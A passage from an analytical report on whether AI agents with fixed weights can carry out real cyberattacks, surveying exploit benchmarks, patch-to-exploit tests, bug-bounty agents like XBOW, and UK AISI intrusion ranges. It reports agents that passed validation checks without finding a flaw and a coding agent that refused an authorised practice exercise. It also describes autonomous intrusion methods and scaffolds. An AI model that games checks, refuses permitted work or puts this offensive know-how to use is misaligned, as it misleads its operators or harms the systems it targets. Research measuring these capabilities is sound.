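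We can't attribute these large drops entirely to familiarity, because OpenAI notes that some of the newer flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. Whatever the right correction is, a model that relied on remembered exploits would score far below 39% on flaws this recent.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none in the top category, Elite.

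### A zero-day exploit in criminal hands

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had joined forces and planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit, a script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

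Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. Its main evidence is the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google adds that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a built-in exception that contradicted the program's own security rule, but people find such flaws too.

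The case also gives little evidence of how well criminals can use AI to get past memory protections, because the exploit used a logic flaw and didn't have to corrupt memory or guess an address. Most of the work was probably in finding the flaw. An attacker who can choose among many flaws can pick ones like this and avoid the difficulties that make ExploitGym hard.

### Patches as a source of exploits

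An attacker can also find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. Once a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to see which code changed, and the flaw was usually in that code. Security specialists call a publicly disclosed flaw an N-day. Attackers can still use it against any machine without the patch.

Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models shorten that work. The researchers gave the models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the text of the security advisories. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first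 exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of them and gained full control of it with eight, at an average computing cost of about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft disclosed these flaws after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized them. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, which makes it less realistic than a test on the whole browser. A real attack would also involve finding victims, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

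The Windows test separates target knowledge from skill unusually well. Claude Opus 4.8 received the same patches and test machines as Mythos Preview. In several attempts it built most of the pieces of an exploit, but it never combined them to gain full control. Mythos Preview succeeded with the same information, so more facts about Windows would probably not have helped Opus 4.8 much. It seems to have lacked skill, which it did not acquire during the attempts.

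Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google later found a criminal framework, exploit_agent, that automates every step from patch to attack.

### Google's counts of exploited flaws

If AI has made exploits much easier to write, attackers should be using more of them. Google recorded 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, a dozen more than in 2024 but fewer than the 100 in 2023 (ITPro, *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year*, 2026). The monthly average rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026, with 22 in August (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 2026). Without August, the 2026 average would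 be a little over nine, hardly more than in 2025.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about seven more a month than in 2025. Zero-days account for three of the seven, and flaws that already had a patch account for most of the rest. We would expect this if attackers were using AI to work backwards from patches, but Google says only that this is "possible".

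None of these figures isolates AI as the cause. The number of disclosed flaws doubled between January and August, which gave attackers more to choose from, whether or not AI wrote the exploits. Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google's researchers warn in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that a single campaign or a vendor's release schedule can move monthly counts this small. The counts also omit undetected attacks. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) separately counts 215 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, up 34%, and judges that most malicious use of AI added to existing methods without replacing them.

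### The PHP exploits that did not work

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, patched two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. In August 2026, specialists at the security firm Calif used AI tools and their own expertise to build working exploits.

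After the patches came out, hundreds of exploit demonstrations that did not work appeared online. Google describes a flood of AI-written exploits whose authors claim they work, and defenders had to check each one. Attackers made millions of attempts on real servers, at first without any known success. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports the first confirmed success, on a researcher's decoy server.

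*php2shell*, by Hacktron, a company that makes an AI agent for finding flaws, offers the explanation that the exploit is real but must be adapted to each target. Hacktron gave five models the same working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different website set-up on an isolated server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. GLM 5.3, an open model, got the exploit to work on its local copy but was still failing against the server after more than 20 hours. The other two open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never completed the first step.

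This test was small and run by an interested party, but it bears directly on the argument from frozen weights. All five models had the exploit and could probe the target, and none could change its weights. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol learned enough about the new set-up within a working day, while 20 hours was not enough for GLM 5.3, which is less skilled. The useless exploits online may therefore be due more to the models available to the people who wrote them, and to how little those people tested the results, than to any general limit on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict and monitor the use of their strongest models for this kind of work, whereas anyone can run an open model.

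## Autonomous agents on public bug-bounty platforms

In a bug bounty, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays them for valid reports. Platforms such as HackerOne publish each organisation's rules and handle the reports. In the year to June 2025, hackers submitted 84,900 valid reports through HackerOne, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025).

Bug bounties are a useful test of AI agents because nobody built the targets for an agent to attack. ExploitGym gives the agent a known flaw and the source code, whereas a bounty hunter usually sees only what a website shows outsiders. The sites run anything from new technology to 30-year-old systems. Each site's owner judges the reports and has little reason to accept a false one.

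The best-documented agent on these platforms comes from XBOW, a startup that sells automated penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems). In June 2025 the agent became the first autonomous system to reach the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard.

### How XBOW searches and checks

As of November 2026, XBOW describes its system as a coordinator that directs thousands of agents. The system first maps the target's pages, inputs and login procedures. In one engagement it found 530 points of access where the customer expected 15 to 30. The coordinator then decides what to test and in what order, and the agents attack in parallel. A test takes a few hours, so no agent runs for long. The map presumably holds most of what the system learns about the site, so an agent needs to remember little beyond its own task.

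A system that makes so many attempts also raises many false alarms. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explains the problem with the example of a medical test for a rare disease, and the same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the places an agent examines has a flaw, and that a model judges each place correctly 99% of the time. The probability that an alarm is real is then

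$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.99\times 0.0001}{0.99\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.01.$$

Although the model is almost always right, 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false. Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't help much. Dolan-Gavitt, who works at XBOW, found that doing so produced very high rates of false alarms.

XBOW solves this by requiring evidence from the agent and checking it with ordinary code, which the company calls a validator. The most important validator is for cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker use a website to run code in another visitor's browser. The validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code ran. For flaws that expose private data, XBOW can plant a secret string for the agent to find, as ExploitGym does. Planting the string usually requires the owner's cooperation, so this method is of little use on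 most bounty targets.

Validators can also fail. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways agents passed the XSS check without finding a flaw. Ordinary code is also poor at recognising logic flaws, including flaws in business logic (the rules a company sets for procedures such as refunds). For some types of flaw, XBOW used a language model as the validator instead.

### The 2025 record

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports nearly 1,060 submissions to HackerOne and gives the outcomes below, which add up to 1,044.

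| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported it |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw no need to act on it |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not describe a relevant flaw |
| New or pending | 158 | The owner had not decided |

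Programmes confirmed 12% of the submissions if only fixed flaws count, and 41% if the 303 triaged reports count too. The triaged reports should count, because an owner can agree that a flaw is real without fixing it. Most of them went to programmes that accept reports without paying for them, and these programmes had acknowledged the flaws but not fixed them. Counting duplicates as well gives a generous estimate of 60%. Duplicates earn no credit on the platform, but they are good evidence of skill if the earlier reports were valid.

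XBOW also claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Its own figures contradict this, though some of the reports marked informative described real flaws of a kind the programme's rules excluded.

According to XBOW, owners rated 54 of its reports from the previous 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. That is 885 ratings, but owners had accepted only 433 reports in total, so more than half of the ratings were for reports that had not been accepted. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* gives XBOW a score of about 17 on the platform's 1-to-50 scale for the impact of flaws. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins took this as a sign that XBOW mostly found flaws of low to medium severity.

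XBOW needed people for some of this work. Its staff built a scoring system to pick promising targets from the hundreds of thousands on HackerOne, and read some of the programmes' rules by hand. One programme didn't allow automated scanners and removed XBOW for that reason. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person gives the system a web address and perhaps a login, and that it then works alone. The company's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne requires, so the published record doesn't show how many bad findings the reviewers removed. De Moor put the rate of false alarms at between zero and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

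De Moor said that the agent's bounties did not cover its running costs, and that engineers should adjust the system if a task needed more than 100 attempts. XBOW used records of the agent's runs on HackerOne to improve its models, so the agent's weights may have changed from month to month, even if they were fixed during each test.

### HackerOne's own figures

HackerOne admitted the first autonomous agents, which it calls "hackbots", in February 2025 (Prins, *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*). By the end of June they had submitted more than 1,100 reports. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting (XSS) (Williams, *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*). HackerOne (2025) puts the number of valid reports at over 560, less than 1% of the platform's total for the year.

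XBOW had made nearly 1,060 submissions by 24 June, so it probably accounts for almost all of HackerOne's count, which is therefore hardly independent confirmation of XBOW's record. HackerOne's figures do add a breakdown by type of flaw. They are heavily skewed toward XSS, which made up only 16% of valid reports on the platform as a whole.

XSS is one of the easiest flaws to confirm from outside with ordinary code, and XBOW had designed its system around such confirmation. The XSS findings may therefore reflect that design as well as the models' skill. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws these agents find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm. An agent might therefore be able to find other kinds of flaw but be unable to prove them in a way its operators would trust.

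In one case Dolan-Gavitt describes, XBOW's staff planted secret strings by hand in Redmine, a project-management program, to mark information that certain users should not see. The agent then found a way around the program's access rules. It had the source code, which made the job easier, and we can't judge from one success how often the method works. Still, the staff had supplied a check rather than a new skill, and the agent found a kind of flaw that validators normally have trouble with.

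XBOW's rise also led HackerOne to change its leaderboard. The ranking awards points for the number and complexity of valid findings, so it favours a company that can test thousands of sites at once. Hackers complained about competing as individuals against a funded company with a staff. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced that the platform would list individual researchers separately from AI-powered collectives. XBOW now advertises that it ranked first on HackerOne "above every human researcher", a broader claim than the US ranking it announced in June 2025. Both rankings mainly measure total output, so they are weak evidence of how the agent compares with a good human on the same target.

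### Figures from 2026

There are few independent figures on autonomous agents for 2026. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports in the year to June, about 9% more than the year before, but its summary doesn't separate agents' reports from people's.

The most detailed record comes from another vendor, FireCompass (2026), which ran its agent on HackerOne and filed 150 reports in the second quarter. Owners resolved 6 and triaged 13, an acceptance rate of 12.7%, compared with XBOW's 41%. Another 58 were duplicates, and counting them as accepted raises the rate to 51%. Owners classed 49 as informative and 6 as not applicable, and had not yet decided on the other 18.

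FireCompass says the duplicates arose because it paid for only one shift of human reviewers a day, which gave other hackers time to file the same flaws first. This is plausible, but the company doesn't give the submission times needed to check it. Competition had also grown a lot since XBOW's run.

FireCompass's agent reported very different flaws than the hackbots of 2025 did. Only six reports in the company's breakdown were of reflected XSS, in which the malicious code arrives as part of a request to the site. In contrast, 35 concerned access control, often because a site showed one customer's data to another. These counts include reports that owners didn't accept, so we can't compare them directly with HackerOne's 78%, but they suggest agents have moved beyond the simplest flaws. FireCompass spent about $5,000 a month on computing, or roughly $790 per accepted report, excluding reviewers'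 pay. It also claims third place on a US leaderboard, but only for one quarter and only among businesses testing web applications.

Clubic's *Codex fonce, Claude Code hésite, Gemini CLI dit non* describes a small test of three general-purpose coding agents by the bounty platform YesWeHack. The targets were practice sites from a training company, and the agents were not told which flaw to look for. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, solved an XSS exercise in under four minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, made no progress for almost twenty minutes on its own XSS exercise because it failed to notice that the site was redirecting its requests. Google's Gemini CLI refused to attack. The times mean little, because each agent had a single run and public exercises may well appear in training data. But Claude Code's failure is informative, because the site's responses contained the information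 it needed.

Most of the other 2026 figures concern people who use AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to its bounty programme in which researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by the spring. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026), report numbers on several platforms began to surge in February 2026, when more capable models came out.

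According to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026), the Russian platform Standoff Bug Bounty received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, 48% more than in the same months of 2025. The accepted share fell to about 26%, from at least 39% in 2025. Hackers using AI found many more real flaws, but they also submitted the kind of worthless reports that have burdened open-source maintainers.

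### New targets and familiar flaws

XBOW's record is strong evidence against the broadest form of the argument from frozen weights. Its agents confirmed hundreds of flaws on live sites. The details of those sites could not have been in any training set, and the agents learned them by probing from outside. One of the finds, a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, affected more than 2,000 machines. For this kind of work, a model can learn what it needs about a target within a few hours.

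The record provides much less evidence about whether a model can acquire new skill. XSS has been a standard topic in security courses for decades, and the other flaws XBOW lists are also of well-known types. XBOW also chose its targets, and has not said how many it tested without finding anything. A criminal willing to rob any company with a weak website can choose targets the same way, but XBOW's totals can't be used to estimate the chances of a spy who wants documents from one particular ministry.

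Flaws in business logic look like a better candidate for something that frozen weights would prevent. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 58% of researchers named them among the flaws that AI tools were worst at finding, and 39% named exploits that need several steps. Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, interviewed the company's chief executive, Kara Sprague, who still considered AI less reliable on such flaws in November 2026. She would not predict how long this would last. (Her company has a commercial interest in human hackers remaining useful.)

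In these cases, though, the agent may mostly lack knowledge of the target. It has to know how the company handles refunds to see that a customer should not be able to approve their own. Some of this is in manuals that an agent could read, and XBOW says its system tests more deeply when customers supply documents and source code. Where nobody has written the rule down, a human hacker has to guess it too. People may guess better, but the bounty figures don't show that changing a model's weights during the job would let the agent match them.

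XBOW's most impressive claim from 2026 is that its agents, with a company researcher involved throughout, combined three previously unknown flaws in the Chrome browser into an attack that escaped its sandbox. The work, in October, took six days, and Google paid $250,000 for it. XBOW doesn't say which steps the researcher contributed, so we can't tell whether the agents would have succeeded alone.

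Bounty hunters also have permission, which gives them an important advantage over intruders. They can stop once they have proved a flaw, and don't normally have to move from the website into the company's internal network. They don't need to hide, so failed attempts do them little harm. XBOW lets customers label its traffic so that their security teams can follow it.

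## Learning an unfamiliar network inside the context window

Unlike a bug bounty hunter, an intruder usually has to continue into the company's internal network and work out what is there. The second premise of the argument for a limit is that an agent can't use what it finds there well enough unless its weights change. Researchers have tested this premise by putting agents with frozen weights into simulated networks and measuring how far they get.

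### How facts about a network reach the model

Reconnaissance inside a network consists largely of running commands and reading the output. One command lists machines, another shows what software runs on one of them, and a third lists the accounts that can log in there. All of the output goes into the agent's context.

The model interprets new knowledge about the target using skills it had before the operation started. For example, the list might contain a machine named HQ-BKP-02, which runs a common backup product. The model has never seen that name, but its training data probably included the product's manual and many complaints from its administrators. It can therefore infer that the machine holds copies of data from all over the company and deserves a closer look.

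Subramani and Arike's doubt about interrelated complexity applies more to facts that depend on one another than to a plain list of machines. An account name in an old script may look worthless until the agent learns, several hundred commands later, that the same account controls a file server. The agent can connect the two facts only if the account name is still in its context or notes.

### How much of a network fits

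The following figures are illustrative assumptions. They describe a company with 300 machines and 1,000 accounts, and an agent with a one-million-token context window.

| Description of the network | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Full output for 300 machines, at 4,000 tokens each | 1,200,000 | 120% |
| Summary of 300 machines, at 150 tokens each | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| Summary of 1,000 accounts, at 30 tokens each | 30,000 | 3% |
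| A 10-token line for every pair of machines | 448,500 | 45% |

The full output doesn't fit, but the two summaries together leave more than 90% of the window free. Relationships between machines take up far more room than lists of machines, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of machines. But few networks need a line for every pair, since administrators usually grant access to whole groups.

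A model can also become less accurate well before its window is full. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full. The paper recommends staying below 40%. For the company in the table, that allows 400,000 tokens, more than five times what the two summaries need. A window of 128,000 tokens would allow only about 51,000, too few for the summaries. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the percentages may well have changed since.

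If a summary leaves out a line that the agent later needs, the agent can usually run the command again. On a defended network, each repeat gives the owner another chance to notice the agent.

### Results on The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built the best-known test of this ability, a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attackers or defenders. This one has four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

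The agent starts with access to the network but no login details, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it can copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

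An agent may use up to 100 million tokens in one run, 100 times the capacity of a one-million-token context window, so the scaffold has to compress the context. Much of the budget probably goes to rereading the context before each command. A thousand commands with 100,000 tokens of context each would use the whole budget.

| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
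| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average; all 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5, first report | All 32 steps in 2 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5, later report | All 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs |

The first two rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes Mythos Preview as the first model to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the later GPT-5.5 figure and the figure for the newer Mythos Preview.

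Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the newer one would still have had at least six of their nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version was probably better, because it also completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which the older one had not. We can learn almost nothing from the difference between two and three successes for GPT-5.5.

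By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open models were further behind. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI has published a paper about the range, so the training data of the summer's models may have included information about it. The paper was still recent when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and is very unlikely to have helped that model. Mythos Preview must have found the passwords and machine names during the run and used them a few steps later. The second premise, stated without qualification, therefore looks false for a network of this size.

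### What more tokens buy

*New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, from The Decoder, describes an AISI chart that plots the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens used. The curve for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, flattens early, while those for the newest models climb steeply beyond the first million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens.

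With fixed weights, the extra steps must come from more attempts or from better knowledge of the network. The chart doesn't show how much each contributed, since even an agent that guessed blindly would get further with more guesses. But more attempts alone are unlikely to explain the later steps, because the steps build on one another and an agent that forgot what the early ones had yielded would have to start over each time.

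Older models could run the same commands and read the same output, but their curves stayed flat as they used more tokens. Opus 4.6 likewise gained little from extra time in ExploitGym. AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits. How much an agent can learn from a target seems to depend on the skill already in its weights. A weaker version of the premise could therefore still be true, in which each model has a ceiling on a given network that only new weights can raise.

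A low token limit can hide where that ceiling is. When AISI estimates how quickly the length of tasks that models can manage is doubling, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. It warns that this limit understates what newer models can do.

The chart's token axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it costs several times as much as the one before. Even so, AISI puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost. A real attacker would probably run out of time or attract attention before running out of money.

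### Reliability over 32 steps

Suppose that an agent gets through each step with the same probability $p$, and that the steps are independent. It then completes all 32 with probability $p^{32}$. The two results for Mythos Preview, 3 in 10 and 6 in 10, correspond to

$$p=0.3^{1/32}\approx 0.963 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p=0.6^{1/32}\approx 0.984.$$

Under this model, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of complete runs. On a chain of 100 steps, the same cut would raise the share of successful runs from about 2% to about 20%. A modest gain in reliability would thus make much longer intrusions feasible.

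The steps differ in difficulty, however, and are probably not independent. An agent that always manages 31 of them but gets past the last only 30% of the time would also succeed in 3 runs out of 10. Greater reliability on the other steps wouldn't help, because its problem would be one missing skill. An agent that misreads the network's layout at step 5 may also still be acting on the error at step 25. Finally, $p$ is the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out, however many tries that takes.

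We can check this roughly from the published averages if we assume that each run went through the steps in order and ended at the first one it couldn't complete. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its first ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps. If each step had an independent 96.3% chance of success, incomplete runs would average about 12. The failures came later than that, as we would expect if most of the early steps were easy and a few later ones were hard. Seven runs are too few to be confident about this.

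### Where agents get stuck

AISI cautions that the number of steps a model completes doesn't explain why it stalls. The model may be unable to do the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. Deng and colleagues looked for reasons by running five published agents on three benchmarks and examining 200 failed attempts.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked a tool or used one incorrectly | 26% |
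| It misread output or lacked technical knowledge | 16% |
| It lost something it had found, such as a password | 18% |
| It committed to one path and missed easier ones | 16% |
| It got the balance between exploring and attacking wrong, often by never acting on what it found | 12% |
| It completed single stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

In the third, fifth and sixth rows, which make up 42% of the failures, the agent generally had what it needed but didn't use it. Agents that committed too early lacked facts about the target, but could have found them by exploring it first. The first two rows mostly concern tools and general knowledge. No category covers facts about the target that the agent had no way of getting.

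Better tools would have fixed a smaller share of the failures in longer attacks. They would have fixed 68% of failures on web challenges of one to three steps, but 21% on a simulated Windows network with five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps.

This is the best support for the second premise so far, since the agents failed to use what was in their context. But Deng and colleagues fixed much of the problem without changing the weights. When they gave one agent the missing documentation for its tools, its score on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. They also built PentestGPT v2, an agent whose scaffold estimates how difficult each path is, drops the hopeless ones and stores findings outside the context. It took over four of the five Windows machines, while earlier agents took over at most two.

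PentestGPT v2 also offers limited evidence on whether a model can have something like the hunches that human intruders develop through experience. In a pilot study, GPT-4o's estimates of how many steps remained on a path were off by about four steps on average, but it ranked the paths much better, with a correlation of 0.71 with the true order. The ranking is mainly what an agent needs to decide what to try next.

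Later results make it hard to believe Deng and colleagues' conclusion that larger models would not remove the planning problem by themselves. On The Last Ones, which is several times longer than the attacks in their Windows test, progress rose from an average of 16 of 32 steps with Opus 4.6 to nearly all of them within about half a year. Scaffolding may have contributed, but better models are the more likely explanation.

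Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, provide better evidence of missing skill. They chose 30 web challenges without public solutions and solved each one by hand, so they knew all were solvable. Each of their three GPT-5 agent designs solved 19 at least once, and so did Claude Code with Opus 4.5. Adding a planner and an evaluator helped the GPT-5 agent solve 16 challenges in all three runs, up from 12, but it still solved only 19 at least once.

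Both systems also failed in the same categories, including business logic and flaws that depend on precise timing. If poor organisation had been the main obstacle, the planner should have produced some new successes. A skill gap shared by the two models fits the results better. Newer weights clearly helped, since the simplest design had solved only nine challenges with the older GPT-4.1. However, Bouchari and colleagues stopped their agents after 50 rounds. With a larger budget, the agents might have solved some of the 11 remaining challenges, just as larger budgets allowed agents to complete later steps on The Last Ones.

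### A network without a planted route

The Last Ones is easier than a real intrusion in several ways. Its builders planted a route through the network, so every step has a solution. The range is small enough that a full description would take only 80,000 tokens, at the 4,000 tokens per machine assumed earlier. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulated corporate network presumably also runs common business software, which the models know from training. This makes the range easier but no less realistic, since real companies use the same products.

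In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows environments for office work, administration and research. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the institute switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse for the test.

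AISI gave the agents no passwords or internet access, only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research environment. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. Twelve successes in a row make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

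The agents' methods matter even more for the second premise. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI said it had not seen a model do such "original and experimental security research" before. This closely resembles the locksmith's work on the strange lock, and the agents did it without any change to their weights.

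AISI was referring to what it had seen in its own tests, and a technique that is new there may already be known to security researchers. The agents may have assembled their techniques from published work, but they still had to find out on the target which ideas worked. They could do that within the context window, without any change to their weights.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to completing The Last Ones, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 differed in a similar way when they wrote exploits from Windows patches. In both cases the weaker model could study the target but didn't learn the missing skill from it.

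The test had flaws that favoured the agents. A misconfigured router gave them access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, so the result is weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. No person or AI system responded to the attacks. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

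Help Net Security points out that Zero Energy is small, with no cloud login services, no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. These would give an intruder more openings but also more to keep track of. Neither range therefore tests whether an agent can make sense of a company with thousands of machines and years of exceptions to its access rules. An agent that needs only one route to the data may never have to understand the whole network, because it can leave most of the machines out of its context.

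## Keeping records across sessions and weeks

Even an agent that ignores most of a network may exceed its context window, or lose all of its context when a program crashes or a provider's usage limit ends the session. The next session starts with only the information about the target that the scaffold loads from an external record.

AI agents can lose track of their work between sessions, even in ordinary programming. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* reports Anthropic's finding that coding agents sometimes ran out of context halfway through a task, so the next session had to guess what had happened. At other times, a later session saw that some of the work was finished and declared the whole job done. A human intruder returning after a weekend would still remember the earlier work. If frozen weights are a serious handicap, we should expect to see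 it in operations that span several sessions.

### What each kind of record keeps

External records come in five main forms, and many systems combine several of them.

| Record | What it keeps | What it loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | A short account of the work so far | Details that seemed unimportant at the time | Usually the model |
| Structured files | Notes by topic, or a log of commands | Anything that has no heading or field | The model, or the developer who chose the fields |
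| Task tree | What the agent has tried and what it could try next | Many links between findings on different branches | The model, or code that updates the tree |
| Database | Separate entries for machines, accounts, passwords and results | Much of the reasoning that connects the entries | Mostly code, under the developer's rules |
| Graph | Facts, and the actions that each fact makes possible | Hunches that no output supports | The model proposes entries and code may check them |

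Anthropic calls the running summary "compaction". A milder method deletes old command output that the agent could fetch again and keeps only a note that the command ran. In its own test, which didn't involve hacking, Anthropic found that this kind of deletion improved performance by 29%, or by 39% when combined with memory files.

The model can maintain the files itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, change and delete files in a directory that it checks before starting a task. In the espionage campaign reported in November 2025, the attackers had Claude Code document the operation in structured markdown files, according to MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques.

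A developer can also set the log's format in advance. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that logs each step's number, the command, and whether it succeeded. They left out the raw output because it overwhelmed the model with irrelevant text. Such a log works well for keeping an agent from repeating a failed command, but it doesn't show why the command failed, so a wrong password looks the same as a blocked connection.

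In the original PentestGPT, from 2024, the model kept a task tree as text and rewrote it as it worked, so a faulty rewrite could damage the tree. In PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues store the tree outside the model and update it with code. When the agent leaves a branch, it saves a summary with its findings, an estimate of the difficulty and suggested next steps.

PentestGPT v2 also has a database of machines, services, passwords, open sessions and vulnerabilities. Code can act on this database without relying on the model's memory. If the agent finds a new password, the scaffold revisits abandoned branches where that password might help. A few lines of code can imitate some of the connections that experienced intruders make themselves.

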